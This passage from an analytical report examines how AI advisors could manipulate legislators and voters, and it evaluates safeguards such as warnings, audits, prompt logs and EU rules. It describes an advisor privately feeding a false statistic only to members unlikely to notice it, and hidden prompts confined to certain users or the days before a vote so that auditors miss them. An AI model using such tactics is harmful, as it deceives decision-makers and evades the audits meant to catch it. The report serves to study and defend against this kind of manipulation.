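The largest difference is that the theory is about people who understand how their information is generated and respond to it rationally (Kamenica 2019), while users don't know the rule that generates theirs. A council member who consults a chatbot may not even suspect that anyone wants a particular result.

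The limit of 60% therefore doesn't apply to a trusting member. If members believe the advisor is honest, it can say "yes" to all 100 proposals and all 100 will pass. Members who completely distrust it will reject everything, including the 30 good proposals. Members could learn the rule if they saw how each decision turned out, but the effects of a rent cap may take years to appear.

The theory also limits how much a sender can gain from people who understand its motives. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing one rational receiver gains at least as much by committing to a rule for what to reveal as by any other form of communication, including one that allows lying. The sycophancy that Egorov and Sonin model is a separate problem, because it doesn't push users towards an outcome that someone else has chosen.

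A system prompt resembles a commitment in that it applies to every conversation until someone changes it. But Kamenica and Gentzkow have in mind rules that outsiders can observe, such as a drug trial that researchers register before enrolling patients. An operator can change a hidden prompt overnight, as happened with Grok, and users cannot hold the operator to the old one.

An ordinary chatbot also doesn't coordinate its conversations. A slanted prompt gives everyone a similar slant, which works more like a public message. Random variation between replies works more like independent private messages. Neither would produce the 75% or 89% in the example, but coordination would be easy to add. Velez and colleagues gave different users of the same service different hidden instructions, and an operator could assign those instructions based on how each user was expected to vote instead of at random.

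In the model, the sender can also find out which proposals are good, and nobody else supplies information. A real advisor often can't predict what a law will do, and members have staff, newspapers and opponents to inform them. Even a little outside evidence can upset a scheme that leaves members exactly 50% sure. The sender could leave a safety margin, but then fewer proposals would pass. If it had to make members of a very large assembly 60% sure, each could receive only 20 false yeses, and 70 proposals would pass instead of 90.

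A manipulative advisor doesn't need such precision when users trust it, and privacy lets it choose which of them see a false claim. If it puts a false statistic in a public report to 200 members, it has to fool even the member who knows the subject best. In private conversations, it can give the statistic only to members who are unlikely to recognise it as false, and it needs just 101 of them for a simple majority.

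## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and for whom?

An assembly can choose its members' AI tools, require members to keep records, and bring them together to compare what they have read. Nobody can do this with ten million voters, who depend on what appears on their screens, outside auditors and the law. The table sorts the main proposals by the step they act on.

| Step | Safeguard | Assembly | Electorate |
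|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Refusing or banning political advice | Poorly suited, since research is a main use | Possible |
| Exposure | An official advisor with its own training | Yes | Risky, since governments want votes |
| Effect on each person | Warnings and disclosure of intent | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on each person | Training in how to check answers | Yes | Only in a short form |
| Effect on each person | Several models, AI debate, written dissents | Yes | For voters who seek them out |
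| Correction | Logged prompts and compared answers | Yes | No, for reasons of privacy |
| Correction | An AI devil's advocate | Yes | No |
| Correction | Independent audits | Yes | Yes |
| Voting | A second vote after a pause | Yes | Rarely |

### Refusing to give political advice

In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Biased advice is one reason for such a ban. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters in 2025 not to use chatbots for voting advice, after it found that popular ones vastly over-recommended two of 15 parties. But Erikson thinks Brazil went too far, because chatbots can help people who would struggle with a party manifesto.

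A ban on recommendations also misses much of chatbots' influence. People mostly ask them for information, and a one-sided comparison of two candidates can sway people as much as a recommendation. Companies' own restrictions are unreliable too. Erikson notes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party anyway.

Refusing all political questions would close these gaps but would also withhold accurate answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for political information before the British election of July 2024. People in its experiments learned about as much from internet search as from chatbots, though chatbots reduced research time by 6% to 10%. If chatbots refused, people who searched instead would therefore lose little besides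 that time, but people who would look nothing up without a chatbot would miss the information altogether.

In an assembly, a refusal would remove one of the advisor's main uses. It would also be hard to enforce, since most of the congressional staff who spoke to the Post didn't know the existing rules.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning, a few sentences long, said that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 other political questions, and the model usually argued against their view. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence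 interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

The size of the effect is less certain than that interval suggests, because 48% is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the warning removed an average of 2.1 from a typical shift of 8.4, a reduction of about 25%. The two calculations probably weight the topics differently.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI, but not that it is trying to persuade them, does not seem to reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew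 they had talked to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

If a campaign has overt conversations with 5% of voters, as in the earlier example, halving the effect would cut the shift from 1.05 points to about 0.5. People who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so campaigns have a reason not to disclose their instructions unless the law makes them. A landlords' association that hides its sponsorship will probably hide its system prompt too. An electoral authority, however, can issue a general warning without the manipulator's cooperation.

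Participants in both studies read the notice just before the conversation. The results therefore don't show whether a lesson would still protect voters months later, or whether people would stop noticing a warning they saw every day.

Software independent of the chatbot could warn people during a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that monitors a chat and alerts the user to flattery, brand favouritism and similar techniques. The 150 participants were planning a trip and researching a work presentation, so the test was not political. Alerts during the chat reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor alerts that required a written response had a significant effect. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed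 moderate effects and doesn't contradict Orchinik and Rand.

People in every group were bad at recognising the manipulation. Four in five never flagged any of it, and participants followed 77% of the sycophantic recommendations. The successful alerts seem to have made people more cautious about manipulation without making them better at spotting it.

Caution can make people less receptive to good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control, with instructions to stay truthful. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people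 who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The participants who read this message wrote more and argued more. That would be a good response to a manipulative chatbot, but this one was truthful. A politician could use the same kind of message to discredit an honest advisor whose reports they dislike.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 political conversations are honest and 10 are slanted, and that a warning halves the effect of every conversation. The warning would prevent half the harm from the slanted conversations, but half the benefit of the honest ones would be lost. A better warning would help people tell honest advice from slanted advice instead of making them more sceptical of both. None of these three political studies compared a warning's effect on honest and dishonest advice, although Orchinik and Rand found that their warning caused no significant loss of trust in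 AI generally.

### An advisor built for an assembly

Špecián suggests that assemblies could require a custom-made advisor instead of using an unmodified commercial one. Its developers might train it on legislative records and writings about deliberative democracy, and it would follow democratically approved rules of behaviour. He argues that these choices involve value judgements that model builders should not make alone.

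Whoever approves the rules could replace the company's values with their own. In a 200-seat assembly, a governing party with 110 seats could adopt rules that treat its own housing policy as the neutral starting point. Legislative records also reflect the priorities of past majorities. Members may have less reason to doubt an officially approved answer, and if they all use the same system, they will share its errors. An assembly could limit these risks by requiring cross-party consent to the rules, publishing them, and leaving members free to consult other advisors.

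Training members is cheaper. Špecián suggests short lessons on how to phrase questions and judge the answers, with teaching materials that anyone can inspect. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for officials and lawmakers by Helming and Marsh, contains exercises that such a lesson could use. Officials can change their stated concern to check for sycophancy. They can also remove the source's name from an argument and ask the chatbot to judge it again. Before opening the chatbot, they can list the groups affected and the main trade-offs, so that a colleague can later see what the AI changed.

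In the guidelines' hypothetical example, an official asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When the official mentions low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends public transport instead. Fact-checking the first answer would not reveal that the chatbot had taken "best" to mean "most efficient". The guidelines include no test of whether such exercises improve decisions, and a member who has ten minutes before a vote will probably skip them.

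Consulting several independent models works best against a slant that one operator has added. Špecián expects false information to show up as disagreement between models, but it won't if the models share the same error or rely on the same misleading source.

Comparing models also won't reveal evidence that they all leave out. To counter selective advice, Špecián proposes debates between AI models, or a written dissent attached to each answer, an idea he takes from Pamuk's work on expert bodies. A dissent could expose a value judgement in the main answer even if no colleague thinks to question it.

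A debate is easier to distort if members are impressed by the side that makes more claims, as participants in the persuasion experiments may have been. Both methods also depend on whoever instructs the models. An operator could tell the dissenting model to raise only weak objections, and the exchange would still look fair to the assembly.

### Records, objections and audits

Colleagues can correct an AI's error more easily if they know where it came from. Helming and Marsh recommend that one named person answer for each use of a chatbot and keep a short record of what they accepted, changed or doubted. A second person would then check the record and send back any work that lacks one. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) add that officials should disclose more as AI moves from polishing the language to supplying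 the substance, and that institutions should remain able to do the work without AI.

These proposals are more specific than most official rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of its research notes that governments often require "human oversight" without explaining how reviewers would detect slanted framing. A busy manager can meet that requirement by signing the document.

Records would also show when many members are quoting the same figure from a single system. Helming and Marsh advise treating such similarity as "shared influence", not consensus.

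Publishing officials' prompts would let journalists and political opponents check them too, but it would give officials a reason to move awkward questions to a private account. The line between official and private use is already a problem. Germany's digital and research ministries both told AlgorithmWatch that their ministers did not use chatbots in an official capacity. Published prompts would also show lobbyists which questions to write web pages for. A parliament could instead give an independent auditor immediate access to the logs and publish them after the decision.

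Comparing members' answers can expose an advisor that tells them different things. Suppose it gives 101 of 200 members a false statistic and the other 99 the true one. A clerk who checks five members' answers at random will find both versions about 94% of the time. But if all 200 received the false statistic, the answers will match and the comparison won't expose it. Many answers will also differ only because members asked different questions. The clerk could reduce these false alarms by asking the same question through several members' accounts.

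An AI could also raise objections that people are reluctant to make. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they could decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group completed two tasks, such as choosing an employee to promote, and in one of them GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

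Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the AI took part. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. But juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and one senior reported increasingly ignoring the AI. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were better. A devil's advocate that objects to everything also challenges true claims, and whoever writes its prompt can choose which proposals it attacks hardest.

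Voters can't inspect one another's chatbots, but auditors can do some of the checking for them. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could therefore notice when its answers become more political. Erikson wants independent audits to cover the quality of voting advice and companies' internal policies on it. Few voters would read the results, but the press would report them, as it reported the Dutch authority's findings.

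Audits work best for large services and national politics. A company could limit a hidden instruction to certain users, or to the last two days before a vote, so auditors with ordinary test accounts might see nothing unusual. Auditors are also unlikely to ask about a judicial race in one county, where a slanted answer could matter most.

### Voting twice

An assembly can reduce the effect of well-timed advice by voting again some weeks later, as many parliaments already do when a bill goes through several readings. In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose an advisor persuades ten members to switch sides just before a vote, so that a bill that would have passed 105 to 95 fails 95 to 105. If votes changed back at the same rate as opinions did in the experiments, four of the ten would still oppose the bill a month later, and it would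 pass 101 to 99.

Manipulation may affect votes for longer than it affects opinions, because members who have committed themselves in public may not want to change sides again. The manipulator can also repeat the conversation before the second vote. Some decisions can't wait a month, and few countries would pay to hold every referendum twice.

### What the law and company policies cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The technique need not be intended to distort people's behaviour, as long as it has that effect.

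These conditions are hard to prove in politics. If an AI advisor gave a council member an invented statistic about rent caps, a regulator would have to show that the member would otherwise have voted differently. It would also have to show that the result was, or was likely to be, seriously harmful, which is probably the question the council was debating.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their ineffective label on this rule. They prefer the approach of the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and to explain any targeting based on personal data. That regulation doesn't govern chatbots, and Erikson reports that major online platforms responded to it by refusing all political advertising in the EU.

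The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, addresses manipulation more directly. The definition of "harmful manipulation" quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) covers targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which includes both voters and ministers. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers that sign the code must work out how each such risk could arise, analyse it, and decide whether it is acceptable before they release a model. EPD wants the list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as messages that discourage people from voting.

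Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues made about as persuasive as GPT-4o took far fewer. The code's duties apply to developers, not to a landlords' association that later adds a slanted system prompt.

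Developers' policies differ on whether persuasion needs a formal threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the problem to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model well below that threshold can still mislead a housing committee, where one slanted briefing may change the result by swaying two or three undecided members.
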